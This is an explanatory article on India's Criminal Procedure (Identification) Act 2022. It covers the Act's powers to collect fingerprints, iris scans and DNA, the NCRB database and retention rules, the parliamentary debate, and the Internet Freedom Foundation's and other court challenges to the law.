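# The Internet Freedom Foundation's case against India's Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022

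## What the 2022 Act allows and how the records are kept

India's Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 (the 2022 Act) lets police and prison officers take fingerprints, photographs, iris scans, blood, handwriting samples and more from people they arrest, detain or hold after conviction. A national bureau can keep the records for 75 years. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights charity in Delhi, opposed the law while it was still a Bill and later asked the Supreme Court to strike down both the Act and the Rules made under it. Much of the dispute is about how the law words what an officer may take, from whom, and what has to happen before a record is deleted.

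### From the 1920 Act to the 2022 Act

The 2022 Act replaced a colonial law, the Identification of Prisoners Act, 1920 (the 1920 Act). The drafters of the 1920 Act said it was needed because police routinely took fingerprints and photographs, mostly without legal authority, and some prisoners had begun to refuse. It made the practice lawful for offences carrying at least a year of rigorous imprisonment (imprisonment with hard labour). Police could take only finger and foot impressions from an arrested person on their own authority, and they needed a magistrate's order to take a photograph. Several states later widened these powers. Karnataka, for example, extended them to people detained under its law against begging.

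In *The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Bill, 2022*, PRS Legislative Research, an independent non-profit that analyses Indian legislation, traces the pressure to modernise the 1920 Act to a Law Commission report of 1980 and an expert committee of 2003. The committee wanted magistrates to be able to authorise blood, hair and saliva samples for DNA. The government introduced the Bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 28 March 2022, and the President assented on 18 April. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2022) brought the Act into force on 4 August and issued the detailed Rules on 19 September. In the Bill's statement of objects, the Home Minister, Amit Shah, argued that newer techniques would make investigation quicker and help raise the conviction rate.

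| | 1920 Act | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What officers may take | Finger and foot impressions; photographs | The same, plus palm prints, iris and retina scans, physical and biological samples and their analysis, and "behavioural attributes" such as signatures and handwriting |
| From whom | People convicted of or arrested for offences carrying a year or more of rigorous imprisonment; convicts liable to a heavier penalty if they reoffend; people under a good-behaviour bond | People convicted of or arrested for any offence; people under a bond for good behaviour or keeping the peace; people in preventive detention; anyone a magistrate names |
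| On whose authority | The investigating officer, the head of a police station, or a Sub-Inspector and above; a magistrate, but only for people arrested at some point in the case | The head of a police station, or a Head Constable and above; a prison Head Warder and above; a magistrate, for any person |
| Where the records go | No national store; state governments make rules on custody | The National Crime Records Bureau, and any agency a state appoints |
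| For how long | No fixed period; destruction or return after acquittal, discharge or release without trial, unless the person has an earlier conviction for an offence carrying a year or more | 75 years; destruction after acquittal, discharge or release without trial once all legal remedies are exhausted, unless the person has an earlier conviction for an imprisonable offence |

### Sections 2 to 6

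Section 2 of the 2022 Act uses the word "measurements" for everything officers may take. The definition covers DNA without naming it, through the phrase "biological samples and their analysis" and a cross-reference to the medical examinations in the criminal procedure code, which include DNA profiling. It gives signatures and handwriting as examples of "behavioural attributes" but does not otherwise define the term, and PRS Legislative Research thought voice samples might fall within it. The 1920 law already allowed photographs, but a digital photograph in a national database can be used in ways that a print in a police file could not.

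Section 3 drops the one-year threshold, so it covers anyone arrested for or convicted of any offence. It also covers people in preventive detention, whom the state holds to prevent an act rather than to punish one. People on the list must give measurements only "if so required", so officers do not have to measure everyone. However, the section does not set a test for when officers should require measurements, or limit them to measurements that would help solve the case at hand.

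The only right to refuse is in a proviso to section 3, which lets an arrested person withhold biological samples unless the alleged offence was against a woman or a child, or is punishable with imprisonment "for a period not less than seven years". PRS reads the quoted words as a minimum sentence of seven years, which would limit that exception to very serious crimes. It also notes that a person arrested for theft could refuse if the victim was a man but not if the victim was a woman. The right covers only arrested people, not convicts or preventive detainees, and neither the 2022 Act nor its Rules require officers to tell anyone that it exists.

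Section 4 gives the records to the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), an office of the Home Ministry. The NCRB collects them from the states, stores them, processes them with "relevant crime and criminal records", and shares them with any law enforcement agency, a term the 2022 Act does not define. It may do this to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute any offence, so a fingerprint from a traffic case is available for a burglary inquiry decades later. The 75-year retention period runs from the date of collection.

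Under section 5, a magistrate may order any person to give measurements if that seems "expedient" for an investigation or proceeding. The 1920 Act limited a similar power to people whom police had arrested at some point in the matter. The 2022 Act removes that limit, so magistrates can also order measurements from witnesses, relatives and bystanders. In 1980 the Law Commission recommended that magistrates record their reasons for such orders, but Parliament did not add that requirement. The right to refuse biological samples applies only to demands under section 3, so on its face it does not restrict a magistrate's orders under section 5. The deletion clause covers people released without trial, discharged or acquitted, which does not obviously include someone whom police never arrested.

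Under section 6, if a person refuses to give measurements, officers may take them anyway, and the refusal is itself an offence of obstructing a public servant under section 186 of the old Indian Penal Code. The 1920 Act made refusal the same offence, but a conviction for it now has greater consequences. PRS gives the example of a man who refuses to give fingerprints, is cleared in his original case and is found guilty of the refusal. Because he is now a convict, the NCRB can hold his prints for 75 years.

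### What the Rules added

The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Rules, 2022 (the 2022 Rules) narrow the 2022 Act in some places and leave much to the NCRB in others. These limits matter most to protesters. Police may not take measurements from a person charged only with breaching a prohibitory order, which magistrates commonly use to ban gatherings, or from a person arrested only as a preventive step. The protection lapses once police charge or arrest the same person for another offence. It also does not mention people who are convicted of breaching a prohibitory order, who come under section 3 like any other convict. For election offences and offences against the authority of public servants, including refusal to give measurements, an officer of at least Superintendent rank must approve the measurements in writing.

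The rules' exclusion of whole groups of people from section 3 may not be secure. PRS Legislative Research, in its review *Criminal Procedure (Identification) Rules, 2022*, notes that under Supreme Court precedent rules cannot alter the scope of their parent Act, and that this exclusion arguably does. The government could also withdraw the exclusion by notification, without a vote on a new Act.

Only "authorised users", police and prison officers approved by the NCRB, can request a search of the database. They send the request from a registered device, and the NCRB runs the match and returns a report. The 2022 Rules require encryption and make unauthorised access or sharing punishable under existing criminal law, but they do not require a warrant, a minimum seriousness of offence or a stated reason before a search.

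The NCRB sets most of the remaining detail in standard operating procedures, which cover which devices to use, how to take and store each measurement, how matching works, and how records are destroyed. PRS sees two problems with this: the government has delegated a rule-making power that Parliament gave it, and the NCRB writes the instructions that it must itself follow. The Rules have to go before Parliament, but it is unclear whether the procedures do.

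Under the 2022 Rules, a request to delete a record goes to a nodal officer, an official nominated by the government concerned with the case. The officer checks that the record "is not linked with any other criminal cases" and then recommends its destruction to the NCRB. The 2022 Act bars deletion only when the person has an earlier conviction, but under the Rules a pending case is enough to block it. Neither the nodal officer nor the NCRB has a deadline, and there is no appeal if either fails to act.

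### References to repealed codes

India replaced its penal and procedure codes on 1 July 2024, according to *How new criminal laws are transforming policing* (Singhal 2026), but both texts rely on the old ones. The official text of the 2022 Act still cited them in October 2025. Under the General Clauses Act 1897, courts ordinarily read a reference to a repealed provision as a reference to its replacement, so the Act's powers continue. The medical examinations in the definition of measurements, formerly under sections 53 and 53A of the 1973 code, are now covered by sections 51 and 52 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita 2023 (BNSS). Talukdar (2025) describes section 51 as allowing a doctor to examine an accused person, including by DNA profiling, at a police officer's request. The same reading applies to the provisions on good-behaviour bonds, preventive arrest and prohibitory orders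 (the old section 144 is now section 163), and to the refusal offence, which has moved to the new penal code.

### An arrest and an acquittal

Suppose police arrest a man with no criminal record for rash driving, which, according to PRS, carries at most six months in prison. Under the 1920 Act, they would have had to go to a magistrate to fingerprint him. Under the 2022 Act, a Head Constable can require his fingerprints, palm prints, footprints, photograph, iris and retina scans, signature and a handwriting sample, even though none of these has any bearing on how he drove. He may refuse to give blood or saliva, but refusing anything else is a further offence.

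The officer uploads the record to the NCRB's database, where it can be matched against inquiries from anywhere in the country. Two years later the trial court acquits the accused man. The record stays, because the 2022 Act requires destruction only "after exhausting all legal remedies", and the prosecution may appeal. PRS observes that a case can take 20 years to pass through the appeal courts. Once the acquittal is final, the Act requires the record to be destroyed unless a court or magistrate gives written reasons for keeping it. But the only procedure in the 2022 Rules begins with a request, which in practice he must make himself, to a nodal officer he has probably never heard of. If police have meanwhile named him in another case, the nodal officer cannot recommend deletion until that case is also over. If he never asks and nobody else acts, a record made in 2026 could stay in the database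 until 2101.

In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and set out what the state must show before it intrudes. The Puttaswamy test requires a valid law, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. A measure is proportionate only if it actually serves the aim and no less intrusive measure would serve it equally well. Parliament passed the 2022 Act, and solving crimes is plainly a legitimate aim. Proportionality is harder for the government to show, and IFF directs much of its argument there.

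### How much the state has collected

Besides the new database, two older NCRB systems are relevant. The Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS) is the national police records network. It carries first information reports (the document that opens a criminal case), investigation papers and charge sheets, and lets police, courts and prisons share data. All 17,762 police stations were using it on 1 June 2026, according to the news agency ANI (*17,762 Police Stations Use CCTNS*, 2026). The National Automated Fingerprint Identification System (NAFIS) is the searchable fingerprint database.

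Published figures for the size of NAFIS differ. Pankaj (2026), in *Defective Fingerprint See Sharp Drop*, gives 11.2 million records, up from 3.2 million in 2012. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2024) told Parliament that NAFIS held 10.6 million records at the end of October 2024, and the ministry's press release *Union Home Minister and Minister of Cooperation Shri Amit Shah addresses the inaugural session* (2026) put India's fingerprint records at about 12.9 million in June 2026. IMPRI's *National Forensic Data Centre* gives 12.6 million for March 2026, with some 90,000 added each month, which matches the ministry's June figure almost exactly. At that rate, Pankaj's 11.2 million looks like a count from around the spring of 2025. Pankaj also reports that 39 per cent of the fingerprint slips police submitted in 2023 were defective, compared with 0.3 per cent a year later.

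Police took fingerprints long before the 2022 Act, so the newer measurements better show what the law has changed. Little seems to have happened for almost three years after the Act came into force. Then the NCRB told districts across the country to set up measurement collection units. The Week's *To add modern biometric identification systems to crime investigation Palghar cops launch MCU* (2025) describes one in Maharashtra that records fingerprints, retina scans, body measurements, scars and photographs, including, where the law permits, images of private parts. According to a headline in The Hindu, *Rajasthan, Delhi police start recording iris, retina, fingerprints of all arrestees* (2025), DNA was not yet being collected.

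The Wire, citing The Hindu, reported in June 2026 that the central database had taken in more than 100,000 DNA records of suspects in five months. An official at the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB) said that iris and retina scans had been recorded since March 2025, and that DNA took longer because state forces lacked forensic expertise and storage. There are now more than 2,600 collection units, and central bodies such as the Central Bureau of Investigation and the National Investigation Agency have access. The forensic laboratory turns each sample into a code, which the NCRB keeps. The official said police were taking samples "in cases punishable by seven years". If that means offences with a maximum of seven years, it is much wider than PRS's reading of the proviso, and some of those suspects may have had a right to refuse.

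DNA collection has begun at scale, and the equipment for iris scanning is at least in place, though neither The Wire nor the ministry gives a count of iris scans or face photographs. At the June conference Shah launched CrPI, the NCRB's software for these records, and urged states to apply artificial intelligence to police databases to profile repeat offenders and prevent crimes. He also called for access logs and third-party audits, which neither the 2022 Act nor the 2022 Rules require. The best available description of how CrPI handles faces is second-hand. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *Police Begin Collecting DNA Records Under the CrPI Act*, an exam-coaching company's digest of The Hindu's report, CrPI can match a crime-scene photograph against records nationwide, and investigators can upload CCTV footage to identify the people in it.

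## IFF's objections to the Bill and the replies

IFF published a short statement when the government introduced the Bill on 28 March 2022. According to Maktoob Media, it listed three expansions of police power: officers could take more kinds of data, they could take it from more people, and the NCRB would hold the records centrally for 75 years. IFF called the third potentially the most concerning. Anushka Jain, then an associate counsel at IFF, made a fuller case on 5 April in *The perils of biometric data collection in India* (2022). IFF's director, Apar Gupta, also wrote about the Bill in The Hindu with the lawyer Abhinav Sekhri.

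Opposition MPs raised many of the same points, and Amit Shah responded at the end of the Lok Sabha debate on 4 April and the Rajya Sabha (upper house) debate on 6 April. Some of his replies answered the objection, but others were promises about Rules that did not yet exist.

### Undefined samples and DNA

The Bill let officers take "biological samples and their analysis" without specifying which samples or what analysis. IFF objected that this left unclear whether DNA was included, even though Parliament already had a separate DNA Bill before it, on which a standing committee had reported in February 2021. Jain thought DNA would inevitably be included because people treat DNA evidence as irrefutable, and warned that poor collection and analysis can make it wrong.

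Shah did not answer the question directly, but his examples implied that the Bill covered DNA. In the Lok Sabha's *Discussion on the motion for consideration of the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Bill* (2022), he described police sending DNA from a rape case to a database of sexual offenders in Chandigarh, which would report a match. The NCRB has since taken in more than 100,000 DNA records, so IFF had read the Bill correctly.

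Another problem is that the 2022 Act does not define "analysis", and a biological sample contains far more than is needed to identify someone. *An Analysis of the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022* (Adrija Ghosh, Hrishika Jain and colleagues, 2022), a brief from the criminal justice research group Project 39A at National Law University, Delhi, points out that the term could extend to physical traits, ancestry and inherited risk of disease. The NCRB apparently now keeps only a code derived from each sample, but the Act does not require this.

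The 1973 procedure code was stricter than the 2022 Act. PRS Legislative Research notes that the code allowed the examinations it listed only where there were reasonable grounds to believe they would provide evidence of the offence. The Act uses the same list but omits that condition. The DNA Bill would have let police take DNA without consent only for offences punishable by death or by more than seven years in prison, but the government withdrew it in July 2023, so those limits never became law.

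In the Rajya Sabha debate, Shah defended the open-ended list by citing the Law Commission's 87th Report (1980). He said the Commission had wanted the list of measurements to grow as science advanced, and had also recommended taking them from more people. He added that several judgments supported the same approach. The best known is *State of Uttar Pradesh v. Ram Babu Misra* (1980), in which the Supreme Court held that a magistrate could not order a suspect to give a handwriting specimen while police were still investigating. The Court suggested that Parliament create such a power, modelled on the 1920 Act.

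The Commission and *Ram Babu Misra* are both good authority for updating the 1920 Act, but they give much less support to the Bill's breadth. According to PRS, the Commission also observed that the 1920 Act rested on the principle that the less serious the offence, the more restricted the power to coerce. Parliament had already acted on *Ram Babu Misra* in 2005, when it gave magistrates the power to order people to provide handwriting samples and signatures. It limited that power to people whom police had arrested at some point in the case, a limit the Bill dropped.

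### Arrest for any offence

IFF's statement misdescribed the old law. Maktoob Media quotes it as saying that police could previously hold such information only for "convicts or those on bail/security". The 1920 Act also covered people arrested for offences carrying at least a year of rigorous imprisonment, and Gupta and Sekhri recognised in their article that it applied to some arrested people. The Bill removed the one-year threshold. That is a smaller change than IFF described, though its complaint about petty offences still holds.

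Jain's examples were smoking in public and traffic violations. Police seldom arrest anyone for either, but under section 3 a conviction is enough, even one that ends in a small fine. P. Chidambaram, a Congress MP and former home minister, asked the Rajya Sabha whether any member could claim never to have broken a law, and gave the example of a bus driver who strays from the bus lane. In the Lok Sabha, his party colleague Manish Tewari was more worried about people under a bond to keep the peace. He said police use that procedure constantly and will take in a whole family after two women quarrel over water. Shah replied that officers could measure only those whom a magistrate had ordered to give security. That answers only part of Tewari's objection, since a quarrel over water can still lead to such an order.

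Shah responded to the general charge of excess by saying that the Bill passed the Puttaswamy test. He told the Lok Sabha that it was proportionate because it applied to everyone police caught and did not single out any one class. That is an argument about equal treatment. Proportionality depends on whether the state needs, for example, a careless driver's iris scan to achieve its aim, and requiring one from every careless driver does not establish that need.

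Shah had a better answer to the objection about protesters, but only on his second attempt. On 4 April he said people detained at a demonstration would not have to give samples, because they could refuse in any case carrying less than seven years in prison. But the right to refuse covers only biological samples, so police could still insist on fingerprints, photographs and iris scans. On 6 April he promised Rules under which nobody would have to give measurements merely for taking part in a political agitation or breaching a prohibitory order. He added that a political leader arrested in a criminal case would be treated like any other citizen, according to Rediff's *Parl passes CrPC Bill, Shah promises exemptions for political detainees* (2022).

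The 2022 Rules largely keep this promise through their exemption for prohibitory orders and preventive arrests. They do not exempt careless drivers or smokers, the people IFF had in mind. The exemption also leaves out people convicted of breaching a prohibitory order, so someone who defies an order and pays a fine of 200 rupees could still have their fingerprints kept on file for 75 years, as PRS had warned.

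PRS questions whether the exemption is valid, citing three Supreme Court judgments from 1975, 1983 and 1997 on the limits of delegated power. Section 3 covers everyone arrested or held in preventive detention, so a rule exempting some of them arguably rewrites what Parliament passed. PRS applies the same reasoning where the Rules widen the law. The 2022 Act lets police and prison officers take measurements, and the Rules add doctors and any person "skilled in taking the measurements".

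The government could defend the exemption by pointing to the words "if so required" in section 3, which leave the decision to officers. A court could treat a rule on when not to require measurements as guiding that discretion without changing the section's list of people. An amendment would have avoided the argument. Shah told the Lok Sabha that he would bring one if the Rules did not settle the matter, and he ultimately relied on the Rules.

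### The choice to refuse

Under the proviso to section 3, an arrested person who falls outside its exceptions "may not be obliged" to give biological samples. Tewari, a lawyer, said that in thirty years of practice he had not learned what that phrase meant. It could mean that police have no power to insist, or only that they might not insist. He wanted the wording changed to "shall not" because he thought criminal law should be clear where liberty is at stake.

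Shah replied that "may" allowed a prisoner to volunteer a sample, whereas "shall" would have stopped officers from taking one. This explanation does not work, because a person who "shall not be obliged" to do something is still free to do it. Shah also gave an assurance that a refusal binds the officer. That is more useful, because Indian courts sometimes consult a minister's speech when the wording of a law is ambiguous. On 6 April, Binoy Viswam, a Communist Party of India MP, proposed changing the wording to "shall not" and requiring a reasoned court order before anyone had to give measurements. The Rajya Sabha rejected both proposals.

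The seven-year exception is also unclear. PRS reads it as covering offences with a minimum sentence of seven years. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as covering offences punishable with seven years or more, which could include many offences with no minimum sentence. Shah spoke only of sentences below seven years, which fits either reading.

Even a clear right would be hard to use, since officers have no duty to tell anyone about it. Ghosh and colleagues also raise an objection under Article 14 of the Constitution, which guarantees equality. They argue that the exceptions depend on who the victim was and how long the sentence is, and that neither affects whether a sample would help the investigation.

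### Self-incrimination and "behavioural attributes"

Article 20(3) of the Constitution protects an accused person from being "compelled to be a witness against himself". Tewari and Chidambaram relied on it, and Project 39A developed a narrower version of the argument. IFF's statement and Jain's article did not rely on it.

The objection fails in its broad form. In *State of Bombay v. Kathi Kalu Oghad* (1961), a majority of an eleven-judge Supreme Court bench held that being a witness means conveying personal knowledge, by speech or in writing. A fingerprint or handwriting specimen conveys no such knowledge. It is material for comparison, and police may compel a suspect to provide it. The Court applied the same reasoning to voice samples in *Ritesh Sinha v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2019). Shah cited both cases and said they required people to give evidence when a court orders it. Section 3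 differs because a Head Constable needs no court order, but the distinction in *Kathi Kalu Oghad* does not depend on who makes the demand, and it covers fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and blood.

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court barred the involuntary use of narco-analysis (questioning under sedation), polygraph tests and a brain-mapping technique, because these extract what a person knows. Chidambaram feared that the Bill would bring them back. Its definition of measurements refers to medical examinations in the procedure code, and the code's definition of those examinations ends with "such other tests". However, the Court had already held in *Selvi* that those words covered only physical evidence, and Shah stated on the record that no provision of the Bill permitted any of the three techniques.

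The remaining objection concerns "behavioural attributes". Ghosh and colleagues observe that this is not a term of art in forensic science, and that officers could stretch it to cover things that are testimony in substance. Viswam proposed deleting the vague words and keeping "signatures" and "handwriting", which would have solved the problem without affecting the police uses Shah described. The house voted that down too. Shah told the Lok Sabha that the Rules would, if members wished, bar the *Selvi* tests without a prisoner's consent. His assurance did not cover psychiatric examination, which Chidambaram had also asked about, and PRS's review of the Rules mentions no such clause. If police did compel someone to answer questions as a "behavioural" test, *Selvi* would be a strong defence. The vague wording is a greater threat to privacy than to the right against self-incrimination, because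 recording how someone walks or types need not involve any testimony.

### Purpose and the conviction rate

IFF argued that the Bill shifted the law's purpose from identifying people to establishing that they had committed crimes. This is partly right, but the 1920 Act already let magistrates order measurements to help an investigation, so identification was never its only purpose. The Bill added a permanent national store of measurements that police can search to find suspects and use to prevent crime as well as prosecute it.

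Shah's account of the purpose varied. He told the Lok Sabha that the government wanted to use the data only to secure convictions. Two days later he told the Rajya Sabha that software would analyse the data to reveal the criminal mindset and the kinds of crime common in each district, so that police could plan around them. In The News Minute's *Why the Bill allowing police to store biometrics should worry you*, Jain said the basic goal was data collection, not criminal identification. Her claim about motive goes further than the evidence, but the second speech supports IFF's complaint that the purpose had no clear limit.

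The main argument for the Bill was India's low conviction rate. Shah cited NCRB figures for 2020: 44 per cent for murder, 39 per cent for rape, 38 per cent for robbery, 29 per cent for dacoity (armed or violent robbery by a gang) and 24 per cent for attempted murder. He compared these with 83.6 per cent in England, 93 per cent in the United States and 97 per cent in Australia. On 6 April, according to Rediff, he said that 66 of every 100 people charged with murder go free, which implies a conviction rate of 34 per cent, not the 44 per cent he had given two days before. The Hindu's *Criminal Procedure (Identification) Bill, 2022 passed in Rajya Sabha* reports that he attributed the higher rates abroad to stricter laws.

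Shah's comparison of conviction rates shows less than he suggested, because most convictions in England and the United States follow guilty pleas, which raise the rate without any contest over evidence. He also said that courts and police drop some 750,000 cases a year for lack of evidence, and that scientific evidence would cut the number by more than half. He did not explain how he arrived at that estimate. A case can lack evidence because a witness changed her story or because police never searched the scene, and a larger database would not solve either problem.

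Jain made a similar objection, but her evidence was weak. She called it a faulty assumption that convictions are low for lack of data, and quoted a government statement listing other causes, such as the complexity of the facts. But that statement explained why cases take so long, not why they end in acquittal. Project 39A had the better argument. Ghosh and colleagues point out that which evidence is useful depends on the case, so collecting every type from everyone does not ensure better investigations. They add that some of the measurements lack scientific support and that the extra volume will burden forensic laboratories. Shah conceded part of this when he told the Rajya Sabha that India did not yet have the trained staff to make forensic evidence compulsory in serious cases.

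Chidambaram overstated the scientific doubts. He told the house that an advisory council to the US President had found DNA analysis neither valid nor reliable. In its 2016 report, the council accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person and of simple mixtures, but criticized its use on complex mixtures from several people.

Shah's strongest example was ordinary burglary. He said that a Kolkata police station with prints from a break-in had to find the thief before it could compare them, whereas with a national search the NCRB could return a name in minutes. This would help police catch repeat offenders who move between states. It is a reason to keep the fingerprints of convicted burglars, but a much weaker reason to keep the retina scans of people arrested for any offence. Shah also argued that better evidence would reduce the pressure on police to use "third degree" methods (torture).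 That is plausible, but the Bill contained no measure against torture, and the Rajya Sabha rejected Viswam's amendment to prohibit harmful methods when officers take measurements by force.

Shah assured the Rajya Sabha that nobody would get data from the records without a court order, and that a computerised register would log the time of each access and the agency that requested it. The 2022 Rules do not require a court order before a search, and Shah was still calling for access logs in June 2026.

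### Bias in police records

If police stop members of one community more often, a database built from arrests will include more of that community's innocent members, and a partial or mistaken match can make them suspects. Offenders from communities that police leave alone are harder to find. Ghosh and colleagues warn that existing biases in the data could lead to discriminatory policing and further stigmatise vulnerable groups.

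In the Rajya Sabha, Sukhendu Sekhar Ray of the Trinamool Congress said that 60 per cent of prisoners awaiting trial came from Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, other disadvantaged castes and minorities. The figure proves little by itself, since by most estimates those groups together make up more than 60 per cent of India's population. Comparing each group's share of these prisoners with its share of the population would be a better test.

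Shah replied that the Bill did not contain the words "Scheduled Caste", "Scheduled Tribe" or "minority", and that all prisoners awaiting trial were equal before the law, whatever their caste or religion. He did not address the numbers. His reply answers a charge of deliberate discrimination in the text, but the critics were concerned about effects, and a neutrally worded law can still have unequal effects when police apply it unequally.

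### Consultation and committee scrutiny

IFF objected that the government had introduced the Bill without public consultation, and asked Parliament to send it to a standing committee. Jain wanted the government to start again with a proper consultation. Tewari pointed to a 2014 policy under which ministries are supposed to consult the public before introducing legislation. It is an executive policy, so failing to follow it does not invalidate a law.

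Shah said that the government had consulted the state governments, writing to all of them and receiving 18 replies. On civil society, he cited letters he had sent to MPs, courts and law colleges about reforming the main criminal codes, and called Parliament the country's largest civil society body. Tewari replied that those letters concerned other laws and that nobody had consulted the public on this one. Shah said he had thought Tewari was asking about the codes, and did not claim any public consultation on the Bill.

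Home Minister Amit Shah promised to send the new criminal codes to a committee, but told the Rajya Sabha that this Bill's changes were not large enough to need one. That is hard to reconcile with his argument that the 1920 Act had become obsolete and that India needed new powers to catch up with modern crime. Chidambaram asked why a reform that had waited 102 years could not wait another 102 days. The Rajya Sabha defeated the motion for a select committee by 97 votes to 59 and passed the Bill the same evening, nine days after its introduction.

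## IFF's Supreme Court petition and the other court challenges

At least four petitions have challenged the 2022 Act in court. IFF and the Criminal Justice and Police Accountability Project, a research and litigation group in Bhopal, jointly petitioned the Supreme Court to strike down both the Act and the 2022 Rules. According to Rediff's *SC rejects plea against law allowing biological sample collection of accused* (2024), Justices Sanjiv Khanna and Dipankar Datta heard the case on 12 February 2024 and told IFF to try a high court first. The petition relied on a data protection law that Parliament passed in August 2023, so IFF must have filed or amended the petition in the six months before the hearing.

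### The hearing

Article 32 of the Constitution lets people go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce their fundamental rights, and Article 226 lets the high courts hear similar petitions. IFF filed under Article 32. Its counsel was Abhinav Sekhri, who had written about the Bill with Apar Gupta in 2022. He told the judges that the case involved a "complex interplay" of laws. He also pointed out that only the states could make rules under the 1920 Act, but the central government now makes them too. IFF was challenging the central Rules, he said.

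Justice Khanna replied that all constitutional courts could deal with such questions, and the bench said it wanted a high court's view. Sekhri's point about the central Rules was a weak reason for bypassing the high courts, because they can strike down central laws, and the Supreme Court observed in *Kusum Ingots v. Union of India* (2004) that such a ruling takes effect throughout the country.

Accounts differ on how the case ended. According to The Leaflet's *SC refuses to examine constitutionality of Criminal Procedure Identification Act*, IFF sensed that the judges were reluctant to hear the petition and withdrew it, with liberty to go to a high court. ThePrint's *SC refuses to entertain plea against validity of Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act* quotes the order, which said the judges were "not inclined to entertain" the petition, left IFF free to file under Article 226 and made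 no comment on the merits. The difference matters little because on both accounts IFF can raise every argument again.

### The people covered and the data taken

IFF argued that the 2022 Act draws no rational link between the people it covers, the data officers take from them, and the prevention and prosecution of crime. Article 14 requires such a link when a law classifies people. The Act's text gives IFF some support, because section 3 applies the same list of measurements to a convicted murderer and to someone under a bond to keep the peace, and lets officers choose which measurements to take.

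But a rational link is easy to show. Fingerprints help police recognise an arrested person who gives a false name, whatever the offence. A retina scan can also confirm who is in custody, even though people leave no retinal traces at crime scenes. IFF has a better chance under the Puttaswamy test, because the government would have to show why it needs a retina scan when it already has ten fingerprints.

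Two students who brought a later case in Delhi tried to show the law's reach with examples, which ThePrint's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on plea against criminal law* (2026) quotes. They said a person convicted of criminal defamation could have to give a DNA swab, which is correct because convicts have no right to refuse biological samples. They also said a person merely arrested for speeding and careless driving would have to give biological samples, but the proviso to section 3 would ordinarily let the driver refuse.

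### Retention and sharing

Section 4(2) sets one retention period, 75 years, for everyone whose record is not deleted. IFF argued that this was disproportionate and failed the requirement that a law restricting liberty be just, fair and reasonable. The government could justify keeping a rapist's DNA profile for decades because old records sometimes solve old crimes, but the Act also keeps a 20-year-old's record until the age of 95 when the only conviction is for a petty offence. It has no shorter period for minor offences and no review after years without reoffending. IFF also relied on Article 20(3), but that article concerns compelled testimony, so it adds little to the argument against retention.

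Harshit Goel, a lawyer, challenged the Act in the Delhi High Court in April 2022. According to MediaNama's summary of his petition, the 75-year period applies to "records of measurements", and the Act does not expressly require anyone to destroy the measurements themselves when it ends. On that reading, police could keep a blood sample after the digital record was destroyed. Goel also warned that police evidence rooms often lack the conditions to preserve biological material, so a sample could degrade and later mislead investigators.

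IFF objected that section 4(1)(d) lets the NCRB share records with "any law enforcement agency" and that the Rules prescribe no specific manner of doing so. The second objection is overstated, because the Rules set out a procedure for searches. However, they do not limit a search to the purpose for which police first took the measurements, and they describe matching, not the transfer of whole records to another agency.

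IFF argued that this breached the principle of purpose limitation, under which an agency uses data only for the purpose it collected them for. The Act names purposes, but "any offence" covers the whole of criminal law. Goel asked whether an agency could use a stored biometric to unlock someone's phone, which the Act does not address. He also noted that private contractors run some of the NCRB's systems day to day, and that the Act does not prevent the bureau from linking the records to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme.

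### Deletion after an acquittal

According to IFF, the Act and Rules were framed so that copies already shared with other agencies would be kept after an acquittal, but the text does not provide for this. The proviso to section 4(2) requires the destruction of all records of the measurements, and a court could read that as including copies. The practical difficulty is that the Rules do not require the nodal officer or the NCRB to recall copies from other agencies.

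IFF had a stronger argument when it complained that acquitted people have to ask for their records to be deleted. PRS, which analysed the Rules separately from the litigation, reached the same view. It contrasted the Rules with the Juvenile Justice Act 2015, under which a board directs the police and its own registry to destroy most records of a child's conviction. Since the burden comes from the Rules and not the Act, a court could fix the problem by striking down only part of the Rules.

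Goel pointed out that the Act does not explain how the NCRB would learn that a court had acquitted someone. The Inter-operable Criminal Justice System already connects CCTNS to the courts' records system, so an automatic notice seems feasible. He also asked who must exhaust "all legal remedies" before a record is deleted. If the state could appeal against an acquittal but chooses not to, he argued, its remedy technically remains unexhausted and the record stays. A court would more likely treat the remedy as exhausted once the time for an appeal had passed, but Indian courts can admit late appeals, so the exact date is uncertain.

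IFF also argued that the law was void for vagueness because the Rules send deletion requests to the nodal officer while the Act seems to leave the final decision to a magistrate. This is one of its weaker arguments. The nodal officer can process a request unless a court or magistrate has ordered otherwise, so the two provisions are compatible. The more serious conflict is over pending cases, which block deletion under the Rules but not under the Act.

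### Delegation and the data protection law

IFF also objected to excessive delegation, because the Rules leave so much to the NCRB's standard operating procedures. Goel argued instead that section 8 of the Act, which lets the central and state governments make rules, gives them no standards to follow. That argument is hard to sustain, because the Act specifies who must give measurements, what officers may take and how long the NCRB keeps the records. His complaint that central rule-making violates federalism is also weak, since the Constitution lets Parliament legislate on criminal procedure.

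The handover to the NCRB is more vulnerable. PRS cites a 2014 Supreme Court judgment, *Siddharth Sarawgi v. Board of Trustees for the Port of Kolkata*, in which the Court wrote that a body entrusted by a legislature with making rules "cannot entrust such task to its subordinates". The government could answer that choosing a scanner or a file format is administration, not law-making. That would cover many of the procedures, but it is less convincing for the procedure for destroying records, which determines whether an acquitted person gets the deletion that Parliament promised.

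IFF's remaining argument was that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 cannot supply the safeguards missing from the 2022 Act, because it exempts government bodies too widely and distinguishes too little between ordinary and sensitive data. Section 17 of the 2023 law does contain wide exemptions. It removes most duties, and the individual's right to have data erased, when an agency processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. The agency must still keep the data secure, but the central government can also exempt whole agencies by notification.

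These exemptions make it harder for the government to argue in court that general data protection law fills the gaps in the 2022 Act, though they do not by themselves make the Act unconstitutional. India had no general data protection law when Goel filed in 2022, and he argued that Parliament should therefore have put at least a basic framework into the Act.

### Goel, Adarsh and the objection to public interest litigation

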